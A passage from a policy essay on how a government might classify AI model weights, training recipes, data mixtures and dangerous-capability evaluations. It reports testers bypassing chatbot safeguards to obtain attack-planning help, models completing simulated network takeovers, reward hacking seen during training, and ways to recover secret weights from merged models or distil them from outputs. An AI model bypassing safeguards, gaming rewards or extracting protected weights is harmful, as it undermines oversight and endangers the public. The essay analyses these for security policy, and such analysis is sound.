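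To compress a model to 4 bits per weight, software rounds each weight to one of 16 values within a local range. This changes almost every number, but the compressed model often performs nearly as well and needs less hardware. A descent rule, which covers any copy derived from a classified model, would cover the compressed model. It would also cover a copy rounded so severely that it produced only gibberish, which a capability rule, based on what the copy can do, would not cover.

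Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of data. Under a descent rule, any model fine-tuned from a secret one stays secret, even if a company has trained it to sort invoices and stripped out everything that job doesn't need. A capability rule would release the invoice sorter once it failed the test. But a model that fails may still have a dormant ability, and further training can sometimes bring it back. A capability rule would also cover an open-weight model that someone fine-tunes until it becomes dangerous, which a descent rule would not.

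Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the software replaces a table of weights *W* with

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables that it multiplies together. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* is 8,192 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 8,192, they contain 262,144 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. The add-on does nothing by itself, so a capability rule has to test it together with the model it fits. An add-on that gives a secret model a politer tone hardly needs protection. If an add-on teaches a public model something dangerous, anyone can download the rest, and the add-on is the only thing left to protect. A descent rule would cover the polite add-on and miss the dangerous one.

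Merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture. If *C* is the secret model, *P* is a public one and *a* is the secret model's share, the merged model is

*M* = *aC* + (1 − *a*)*P*

Someone who has *M* and *P* and knows the share can solve for the secret weights:

*C* = (*M* − (1 − *a*)*P*) / *a*

If the weights of a merged model *M* are an equal average of those of a secret model *C* and another model *P*, then *C* is 2*M* − *P*, apart from rounding errors. The merged model may therefore contain a nearly complete copy of the secret one, even if it performs badly and fails a capability test. When the secret model's share is 1%, the calculation multiplies any rounding errors by 100 and may recover very little. A descent rule, which covers any model derived from a secret one, would cover both merged models, although only the first is clearly a disclosure.

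### A definition that depends on what a thief could restore

A better rule would start from the training run and ask what someone could recover from a file. One illustrative version, which no legislature has proposed, is:

"Covered weights are all numbers, including biases, that a model learns in a covered training run after a stated point, whatever their format or precision. The term also includes any file from which a competent person could restore most of the model's performance at a small fraction of its training cost."

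The word "biases" appears because engineers sometimes list biases separately from weights. Biases are learned numbers that a network adds after multiplying by its weights, and RAND counts both as weights.

The restoration test covers the 59 files, the 4-bit copy and the merged model with equal shares. It excludes the ten numbers in a chart and probably the invoice sorter. It also excludes the polite add-on, because someone who had only the add-on would still have to steal the model. The dangerous add-on to a public model needs a separate entry, because no covered run produced the add-on or the model.

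The main weakness is that "most" and "a small fraction" need numbers, and measuring them takes expensive experiments that an engineer cannot run when deciding how to mark a file. A guide would therefore have to treat parts and descendants as covered until an official releases them. This would protect too much at first, but officials could publish releases for whole groups of harmless files, such as charts and small samples.

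A definition also doesn't extend the government's authority, so a privately owned file could fit this definition and still fall outside Executive Order 13526.

### Distillation from outputs

A distilled model doesn't fit the definition, because its developer needs only the original model's answers, not its files. The distilled model can have a different architecture and need not share any weights with the original.

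The amount of data can be small. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, or roughly four gigabytes of text, about one five-hundredth the size of the 2.1-terabyte weight file. This data leaves through the service that the company sells. A student model trained on it would not acquire all the teacher's abilities, but it might acquire much of what the questions covered. The company can look for suspicious patterns of questions, but the developer can respond by spreading the questions over many accounts.

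RAND listed distillation among 38 ways of attacking weights, along with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights themselves. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was highly uncertain. Fourteen of the 32 people interviewed worked at frontier AI companies, so outsiders' lack of access probably didn't fully explain the uncertainty in 2024.

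Distillation has since become a stated government concern. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), the June memorandum that directs officials to help companies secure their AI, names "malicious distillation attacks". It allows for shared threat intelligence, joint testing of defenses and help with vetting staff. It does not make any model's outputs secret. It also does not define malicious distillation, which matters because companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones.

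The law could treat a student model as a descendant of its teacher by defining descent to include training on outputs. Almost any new language model might then descend slightly from a secret one, because people post text from popular models all over the internet and developers collect it with everything else. Requiring a minimum amount of such text would exclude most accidental cases, but someone would have to prove how much of the training data came from the teacher, and the student's developer would hold the evidence, possibly in another country.

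A capability rule covers any model that passes the test, regardless of its origin. That includes student models, but also models that other companies developed independently. Those companies' own work would be classified even though they had taken nothing. A drafter who wants to protect only the original developer's work therefore has no good way to cover students. The law can limit large-scale questioning through terms of service, access rules or penalties for fraud, without classifying any files.

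### A secret file behind a public service

It is unclear how a model can be a state secret if anyone with a credit card can use it. Customers, who can include foreign intelligence services, know what the model can do, can use it to write code or plan an experiment, and keep what it produces.

*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (Just Security, undated) describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Each model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as technical data under the arms export rules. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the result shows only that the models can produce information of the restricted kind. Keeping the weights secret would not have prevented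 these answers, because the testers needed only ordinary access to the models.

The weights file can stay secret while the public uses the model, because users only get access to a service. The company running that service can refuse a request, record it, suspend the account or withdraw the model. In June Anthropic could switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone, which it could not have done to a stolen copy on someone else's computers. As Just Security points out, someone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it or study it to build a competitor.

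This reply seems right, but how much it supports secrecy depends on the service's safeguards. An official would have to describe what damage someone with the file could do that a customer could not. A thief who removes the service's block on help with cyberattacks gains a lot if the block is reliable, but less if customers can easily get around it. Just Security reports research in which professional testers bypassed safety defenses more than 70% of the time. Possession would still matter because the company could not see what the thief was doing or withdraw the model.

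Classifying weights creates a practical problem because serving a model requires copies of them. A data center must load the weights into its chips' memory before it can answer requests, and a popular model may run in many data centers at once, perhaps in several countries. If the weights are classified, each of those data centers holds classified information and needs staff and buildings cleared to handle it. Thiergart lists as an open question whether companies could continue to serve models at all under the strictest security level.

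A government could avoid much of this by classifying the weights only before release, or only for models that the company never offers to the public.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

A 2025 transfer shows why a copy's location doesn't settle its classification. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative came to Los Alamos National Laboratory that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The weights were to be installed on a supercomputer called Venado, which is now on a classified network, where scientists use it for nuclear weapons research.

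Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed part of this in August, when it announced that Venado was running o3 after moving to a classified network "earlier this year". OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) confirms that the company deployed reasoning models there for three nuclear laboratories. Neither source mentions briefcases or describes the weights as classified.

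Vox says the machine moved in August, after a period of wider scientific work, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May, describes the move as already under way. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent some months on an unclassified network, which would be strong evidence that they were not classified at the time.

The armed escort doesn't show that the o3 weights were classified either, because a company has commercial reasons to guard such a valuable file. OpenAI was also selling the public access to o3 from copies on ordinary commercial servers. Classification applies to every copy of the same information, so if the weights had been classified, those commercial copies would have been too.

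A classified network is one the government has approved for classified information, but it can also hold unclassified software. Staff at Los Alamos would have to protect the machine, the weapons data and any classified answers the model produced. They would normally also have to treat the machine's storage drives as classified, because weapons data could end up on them. The same weights can therefore be on a classified drive at Los Alamos and on an ordinary server elsewhere without being classified themselves.

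Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI would provide models for the Pentagon's classified network through the cloud and keep control of its own safety systems. The June memorandum may change how much control companies keep. Its policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially modify a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A copy that the supplier cannot switch off is more plausibly under government control, which would make it easier to argue that an official may classify it under the executive order.

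Government training could produce classified weights more directly. If staff at Los Alamos fine-tuned a copy of o3 on secret weapons data, the new model might reproduce some of that data when questioned. Its weights could then be classified, even though the original o3 remained on public sale. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype in which Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore trained a model on separate data and exchanged only the weights, which software averaged after each round. In the article, an official said that the nuclear weapons agency would need to train and retrain models on classified datasets. If it does, keeping each dataset at its own laboratory won't be enough to protect it, and the laboratories will have to decide how to classify the weights they exchange.

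## Architectures, training recipes and data mixtures

A thief who copies a weight file gets one model, while someone who learns how a company designed and trained that model has nothing to run but may be able to build several models of their own. This know-how can be a line of mathematics, a large body of software or something an engineer remembers.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, defines this information in detail. RAND published the paper in July 2026 as an extension of its earlier study of weights.

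### RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight

In their definition, an algorithmic insight has to be new, and it has to make an AI system materially better, for example by making it more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. They divide insights into three classes:

1. Training-time insights include architectures, training algorithms, new ways to clean or select data, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model improves with more computing and data.
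2. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and software trains the model to give the kind they prefer.
3. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering. Examples are compressing the weights and connecting the model to other software.

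The definition covers both an idea and its implementation. It excludes weights, raw data, computing power and public knowledge, such as the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight. However, it includes public knowledge that a company has packaged into a proprietary implementation. This exception would cause trouble in a statute because it could make most of an AI company's code secret, since nearly all of that code is a proprietary implementation of public methods.

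The classes also overlap. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, both as an architecture and as a way to improve finished models. The overlap is harmless in a security manual, but if a law gave the classes different levels of secrecy, engineers wouldn't know which level applied to mixture of experts.

The research centered on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person, and RAND added interviews and a literature search. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for adversaries of different strengths and how well defenses would work. The research produced a catalog of 44 ways to steal insights and defined five levels of security. Because the panel was small, the ratings are best read as informed opinion.

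Six properties determine how hard an insight is to protect and how attractive it is to steal:

- **Size:** how much someone would have to copy or remember
- **Access:** how many people need the insight for their work
- **Medium:** where it exists, for example in code, documents or memory
- **Observability:** whether outsiders can infer it from the system's behavior
- **Transferability:** how well it works on other models, hardware and tasks
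- **Shelf life:** how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The experts rated attacks and defenses, not the value of particular insights, so this finding is a judgment based on examples. The examples are still enough to worry someone drafting classification rules, because some of the most important ideas in AI are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

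Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organization to decide which insights deserve protection by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Someone drafting a classification rule can use their vocabulary but still has to list the insights the rule covers.

### Four examples

The transformer is the architecture behind most language models. Researchers at Google published it in 2017. Its central operation, attention, fits on one line:

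softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The network computes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value, and *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of those lists. The formula compares each word's query with the other words' keys. Softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one, and the formula uses those weights to average the other words' values. The number *d* is the length of each key.

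The table compares the transformer idea, a reinforcement-learning method for teaching a model to reason, a company's full training pipeline, and a data mixture. The entries are rough judgments, and a particular company's pipeline or mixture could differ.

| Property | Transformer idea | Reasoning method | Full pipeline | Data mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few equations | A formula and a page of settings | Tens of thousands of lines of code | A short table, plus filtering software |
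| Access | Everyone who builds the model | The post-training team and some engineers | Many people, few of whom know all of it | The data team and its managers |
| Medium | Code, documents, memory | Code, documents, memory | Mostly code and configuration files | Configuration files and memory |
| Observability | Partly, from speed and behavior | Users see the reasoning but not the settings | Very little | Hints, from what the model does well |
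| Transferability | Very high | High where software can check answers | Low, because it fits one company's machines | Moderate, because it fits one set of documents |
| Shelf life | Many years | Perhaps months before others find it | Until the company rebuilds it | Roughly one generation of models |

The full pipeline is the easiest of the four to protect, because a thief would have to copy a lot of code and then adapt it to different machines. The transformer idea is the hardest, because everyone who builds the model has to know it and can remember it, and it works almost anywhere. If Google had wanted to keep it secret, ordinary computer security would have done little to help.

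A rule limited to one medium, such as source code, will miss copies in other media. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid pairing each kind of insight with its own protections. A training recipe can exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. The law would have to define the information itself and cover it in any form.

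### Three levels of detail

A narrower rule could separate three levels of detail: whether a company uses a technique, how the technique works in general, and the exact settings. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published all three for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The first level is that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, to teach a model to reason.

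The second level is the general method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers. A program marks them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem. If *r* is an answer's reward, its advantage *A* is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training software makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive advantages, but limits how much the model can change in one update. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that question.

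The third level is the settings. DeepSeek set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.000003. At each step, the model answered 32 questions, writing 16 answers to each. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and performance then jumped. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions. On a simple reading, these figures imply a set of about 208,000 questions (10,400 × 32 ÷ 1.6), so settings for a training method can also reveal a dataset's size.

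Classifying the settings and leaving the first two levels open seems natural, because engineers can easily recognize an exact number and researchers could still discuss the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an example of how this could work inside a company. A data researcher, Dr. Chen, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company without internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of RAND's five security levels, a colleague with access writes a summary that explains the effect of the data but omits the recipe's techniques and settings. The company logs the transfer, and its monitoring software raises an alert because the two groups have not exchanged material before.

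But the most detailed level isn't always the most valuable. Someone who knows the attention formula knows most of what matters about the transformer and can find workable settings by experiment. For R1, the first level may have been the most valuable when it was new, at least in combination with the result. During training, the preliminary version's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without prior training on human-written examples of reasoning. A rival who learned only this would know that the approach was worth a large investment.

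Settings also tend to suit a particular model. DeepSeek warned that setting its limit on updates too low would discard much of what the model could learn from, while setting it too high could make training unstable. A rival with a different model would probably have to search for its own value, although DeepSeek's would be a helpful starting point.

A rule can't protect the same level of detail for every technique. For a familiar technique, classifying the settings may be enough. For a new one, the general method would also need protection, and sometimes so would the fact that the company uses it. An official would have to estimate how much work a competent rival would still have to do after learning each level of detail.

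### Published recipes

Much of the material such a rule might cover is already public. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.788 million hours of processor time at a cost of about $5.5 million. DeepSeek then made R1 from V3.

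DeepSeek also published evidence about which techniques work. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes ablations, experiments that compare two models trained in the same way except for one change. In one, DeepSeek trained models to predict more than the next token. On a programming test, a small model's score rose from 20.7 to 26.8 and a large model's from 44.5 to 53.7. On a broad knowledge test, the small model's score rose from 50.0 to 53.3, but the large model's fell from 67.5 to 66.6. A rival who reads the results can skip the experiments, which included training the large model, with 228.7 billion parameters.

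Developers also publish failed attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the path from GRPO to R1 and notes that the first version of the R1 paper recorded two attempts that failed early in development. Such failures are as much a part of a recipe as the successes, since knowing about them saves a rival from repeating them.

After DeepSeek published GRPO, other groups quickly modified it. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several variations. One removes the division by the standard deviation to reduce bias. Another discards questions for which all 16 of the model's answers are wrong. An official who tried to classify GRPO in late 2025 would have had to deal with these public variants as well.

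Published accounts still leave out a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's figure for the cost of its final training run excluded earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. DeepSeek could also use that hardware for other things, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure what the recipe cost to develop. But a company that copies a finished recipe avoids costs that the final-run figure excludes.

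DeepSeek has disclosed more than the leading US companies, and it was still publishing detail in January 2026. Its revised R1 paper from that month includes the settings above and refers to supplements on infrastructure, cost and problems with rewards. When DeepSeek compared V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, it left their architectures and sizes blank, although it gave both for models from Meta and Alibaba. RAND's July 2026 study treats frontier developers as holders of valuable unpublished methods, though some of these methods appear in general terms in marketing material.

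A list entry that covered "the settings of any reinforcement-learning method for reasoning" would cover even a paper that anyone can download. The drafter could exclude published information, but whoever applies the rule would then have to keep up with the literature. A company might also use a published method with one secret change, and the entry would have to protect that change without classifying the rest of the method.

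### The parts of a data mixture

RAND's definition of an insight excludes raw data but includes strategies for choosing and cleaning it. A drafter needs to divide training data further, into raw documents, proportions, filters, synthetic data and training environments.

Raw public documents are the weakest candidates for secrecy because they remain public after a company trains on them, and other companies can download them too. Private documents may need protection, but for other reasons, such as privacy or copyright.

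The proportions are more useful to a rival. If mathematics hypothetically made up 10% of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the model would train on 1.48 trillion tokens of it. If the company had only 300 billion distinct tokens of mathematics, it would have to repeat them about five times. A rival who knew the percentage and the size of the collection would learn, without running experiments, that this much repetition was acceptable. But the best percentage depends on the quality of the documents, so a rival with a worse collection might gain little from copying it.

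Filters are rules and programs that remove unwanted documents. Most remove duplicates, spam and broken text, and developers have published many examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite C4, a cleaned collection of web pages whose history shows that filtering decisions can materially affect a model's performance. An unpublished filter could therefore be a valuable secret, but a better spam filter could hardly justify classification unless it gave a developer a very large advantage.

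Synthetic data is text that models have written. DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions. An internal version of R1 helped to generate the examples on mathematics, programming and logic. An older model wrote answers for creative writing and simple questions, and people checked them. Another developer can use such data for distillation, so it resembles a model more than it resembles the public web. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, puts one stage of R1's training at roughly 800,000 examples, including the best answers from an earlier version of the model. If a company classified the earlier model's weights but left those answers unprotected, a thief could take the answers, which are a smaller file, and use them for distillation.

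Training environments are sets of tasks with software that scores each attempt. DeepSeek's are harmless because they check mathematical answers and run code against tests. But a company could build an environment from copies of vulnerable computer networks and reward a model each time it broke in. Anyone with that environment and a capable open-weight model could train the model to break into networks. The environment would deserve protection even if every vulnerability in it were public, because it would save others the work of turning those vulnerabilities into exercises.

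### Secrets assembled from public documents

The cyber environment is an example of classification by compilation. Under Executive Order 13526, the separate items would stay unclassified, but the collection could be classified because it reveals an additional connection.

Compilation matters most for documents that a company removes from its training data. Suppose a developer doesn't want its model to help with biological weapons. Specialists go through millions of papers and identify 4,000 that describe how to make a pathogen more dangerous or easier to spread, and the company deletes them. The additional connection is the specialists' judgment about which papers are useful, and it makes the list of deleted papers an excellent reading list for someone who wants to make a weapon.

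The filtering software may need the same protection as the list, because anyone with the software and access to the same papers can use it to reproduce the list. They may also be able to run it on new papers to keep the list up to date.

The owner of the list could share it by replacing each document with its hash, the short fingerprint introduced above for weight files. Other developers could then delete matching documents without seeing their titles. This protects the list only from people who don't have the documents. If the papers come from a public collection, an attacker can hash every paper in it and look for matches. It would be safer for the owner to check other companies' data itself, though those companies would have to hand over data they might prefer to keep private.

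If the list is classified, companies without cleared staff can't use it to clean their own data, and their models may be more dangerous as a result. A government could keep the list secret but publish the general categories of material that developers should remove. Developers would then get some of the benefit, but they would have to repeat the specialists' work.

A compilation rule can also cover too much. Almost every language model dataset is a collection of individually unclassified documents, selected using somebody's judgment. A drafter would therefore have to specify what a protected collection reveals. "Papers that specialists identified as useful for making biological weapons" does this. "A selection of documents that improves model performance" would cover most of the industry's data, and engineers could not tell how many documents they could take from a collection before the sample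 became classified too.

A list prepared by a national laboratory would also meet the order's condition on ownership or control more easily than one compiled by a company's own biologists.

### Legal duties to describe training data

Classifying data mixtures could conflict with laws that require developers to disclose information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. California requires many developers to publish a summary of their training data but exempts systems built for national security and supplied only to federal bodies. The exemption wouldn't cover a commercial model with a classified data mixture.

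A federal secrecy law would normally override California's law, but it would not override European law, so a company might have to choose between breaking US law and withdrawing its model from Europe.

Separating levels of detail would prevent much of this conflict. A summary can name a dataset's main sources without giving the exact proportions or the filters, so a US rule could leave the main sources unclassified and protect only the finer detail. Synthetic data is harder to handle this way because, if a secret model generated part of the training set, even a general statement about where the data came from could reveal that the model exists.

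### The value of an insight compared with a model

The case for secrecy depends on how much a rival would gain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. A stolen weight file gives an adversary one model to run and adapt, whereas a new training method can improve every model it trains afterward. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary that had obtained the core techniques before they were published could have made each later generation of its models much more useful. New methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, so they can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

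Two other works support protecting insights but don't rank them above models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) name model weights and research ideas together as the main sensitive information in AI. They worry, for example, that officials in an adversarial country could pressure a visiting researcher to reveal research ideas before letting the researcher leave. Barnett and Scher argue that algorithmic secrets could let developers train powerful models with fewer resources or give them new capabilities, and that protecting these secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

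RAND's claim depends on the adversary having the computing power, data and skilled engineers needed to use a training recipe. A small terrorist group that stole the full pipeline for a frontier model could do almost nothing with it except perhaps sell it, while a rival state or large company could do much more.

Post-training and inference methods can improve a public model without the cost of training a new one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that these methods may deserve particular attention because small teams or individuals could use them. A drafter worried mainly about terrorists should therefore look at these methods first, while one worried about China should care more about efficient architectures and large-scale training.

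This complicates the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, who think AI information can't plausibly be made secure against a superpower. They would aim for enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak information for ideological reasons. That may be reasonable for weights, which a group can run fairly cheaply. But for large-scale training recipes, it would work best against the people least able to use them.

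Barnett and Scher suggest identifying the most important insights by measuring their compute multiplier. A technique that lets a company reach the same performance with one third of the computing has a multiplier of three. A law could protect techniques above a stated multiplier. But the multiplier depends on the test and the size of the model. In DeepSeek's experiment, predicting extra tokens helped both the small and the large model at programming, but helped only the small one on the knowledge test. A company would need expensive experiments to establish a single reliable multiplier, and might have to share the technique with more people to run them.

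### Independent discovery, open research and memory

Secrecy about a method gives no lasting advantage if rivals can find the method themselves. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. DeepSeek published R1 and its method four months later. DeepSeek had some help, because it could use o1 and see that the general approach worked. But it had introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2024 before o1's release, and OpenAI's silence about its settings evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from finding its own.

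Some methods leave fewer traces than a reasoning model does. A small change to the training software may reduce costs without altering anything users can see, so it could stay secret for longer. Even then, secrecy would probably only delay others from learning the method. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about export controls and related tools in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, finding that they can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. A delay can still be worthwhile, but an official would need to estimate its length to set a date for the secrecy to end.

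Classifying training methods would immediately set back open research. The groups that modified GRPO needed its formula to see what was wrong with it. If DeepSeek had disclosed only that it used reinforcement learning, those groups would first have had to work out a method of their own. The original developer also benefits from outsiders' improvements. A country that classifies its methods while its rivals publish theirs could still read the rivals' work, but its uncleared academics couldn't build on the best domestic work.

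Safety findings are often part of a recipe too. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score answers on reasoning tasks because it had seen that they were open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. In a later stage of 1,700 steps, it used scores based on human preferences only in the last 400, because it found that more such steps could lead to reward hacking. Other developers need to know about this problem, but the warning includes an exact training setting. A rule could exempt safety findings from secrecy, but developers would still have to decide how much of the recipe they could reveal to explain a finding.

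Reinforcement learning from human feedback presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. RAND uses it as an example of an insight an adversary would want, but developers also use it to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If a government had classified it to protect a commercial or military lead, it would have kept a safety technique from everyone else.

Much of this knowledge is also in people's heads. The experts at RAND's workshop consistently rated human intelligence as the most serious type of threat. This category includes bribery, planted job candidates and casual conversations that reveal more than the speaker intended. They judged that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. Classification would let the government punish an engineer who described a secret method to a new employer. It would do much less to stop an engineer from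 avoiding experiments that failed at the last company. The engineer might not know whether a hunch came from a classified result or from ten years of experience.

Stricter measures could reduce the number of people who know a complete recipe. At its highest level of security, RAND would keep staff with access to the most sensitive insights in a single compartment, ban remote work on those insights and restrict travel, and it also lists on-site living quarters. The experts agreed that dividing up information was essential, but they disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worth the lost productivity. AI researchers often need to combine ideas about data, architecture and training, and a researcher who works on data can't easily notice that it would suit a different recipe if she isn't allowed to know the current one.

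Personnel rules could also send the knowledge abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many other researchers would have trouble getting a clearance. If a law barred these people from working on classified recipes, some would leave for foreign competitors, and they would remember the recipes they had already worked on.

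## Dangerous-capability evaluations: scores, methods and findings

Unlike a training recipe, which explains how to build a model, an evaluation measures what the finished model can do. An attacker could use the score to choose a model, and a hospital could use it to decide how urgently to repair its network. The same evaluation may also produce a working attack, which is far more dangerous to publish than a score. A rule that treated all "evaluation results" alike would have to either withhold the score from hospitals or make the working attack public.

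### Seven parts of an evaluation

The table divides an evaluation into parts that a drafter can treat separately. The last column is a judgment, and unusual cases would need different treatment.

| Part | Who could misuse it | Who needs it | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that a test took place | Spies looking for a model to steal | Congress, customers, other evaluators | Open |
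| Task set | Developers who train on it, adversaries who want to know what officials fear | Evaluators who want to repeat the test | Private, but classified only if the tasks contain real secrets |
| Prompting and equipment | Attackers who want the same performance | Anyone interpreting the score | Open in outline, with the software private |
| Score | Attackers choosing a model | Defenders, customers, the public | Open |
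| Transcripts | Anyone able to copy the steps | Researchers checking that the score is genuine | Private, and classified if they contain a usable attack or design |
| Vulnerabilities or designs found | Attackers and weapons makers | Whoever can fix the vulnerability | Vulnerabilities secret until fixed, weapons designs secret for longer |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Users who want to get around them | The developer, and others with similar safeguards | Open that they exist, with the method secret until fixed |

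A foreign intelligence service that learned of a government test might infer that an unreleased model was worth stealing, but it could probably infer as much from the developer's reputation. Keeping the test's existence secret, however, would prevent Congress and customers from asking about it.

Prompting and equipment can change a model's score considerably. Evaluators often connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure. They also decide how many tokens the model may use and whether to switch off its safeguards. Readers need to know these conditions, but a one-paragraph description is usually enough. The scaffold's code is more sensitive than that description because an attacker could use it as a ready-made tool.

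If a model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the supplier needs the details at once, and most of the danger ends when customers install the fix. Classification could delay the fix because the supplier's engineers may not have clearances. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) notes that the June order also directs agencies to create a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Classifying every flaw that a government test finds would undermine the clearinghouse. A dangerous pathogen's design can't be patched like software, so officials would have no comparable point at which to declassify it.

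Weaknesses in safeguards fall between these two cases. A company can fix a service it runs, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model. A method of removing that model's safeguards therefore stays useful for as long as people have the copies.

### What published evaluations include

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published detailed results from its April 2026 cyber tests of an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One test, The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

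In May, AISI reported that a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the nine successes were distributed at random among all 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more about 18% of the time. Readers can check this only because AISI published the number of attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

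AISI also published the test conditions. It gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges and found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The April version failed Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

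If a government classified these conditions but not the scores, the scores would be misleading. Readers might take 3 of 10 as the chance of taking over any company, and the failure on Cooling Tower as a sign that factories were safe.

Attackers can learn from AISI's post that Mythos is good at this work and that more tokens help, but the post contains no transcripts or commands they could copy. Defenders learn that attacks on weakly protected networks have become easier, and AISI advises them to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. Repeated publication also shows how fast the threat is growing, which a single score would not. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to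 4.7 months.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Investigators got around the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, each time in less than 12 hours. GAO released these findings in November but withheld the prompts and the methods of bypassing the safeguards. It also withheld the "recipes" for the attacks, one of its officials said in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

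GAO's detailed findings don't name the platforms, which keeps attackers from learning which one to use but also hides the worst performer from customers. Customers lost little in this case, because GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests included too few trials to compare platforms.

The Law Reform Institute made a similar choice in its test of outputs covered by the arms export rules. It published the finding but did not name the categories of weapons it had tried. Just Security explains that naming them could show people how to get around the rules. Evaluators can evidently publish findings and withhold methods without a classification system, although a private institute has much weaker ways to punish a leak than a government does.

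### Reasons for and against secret test sets

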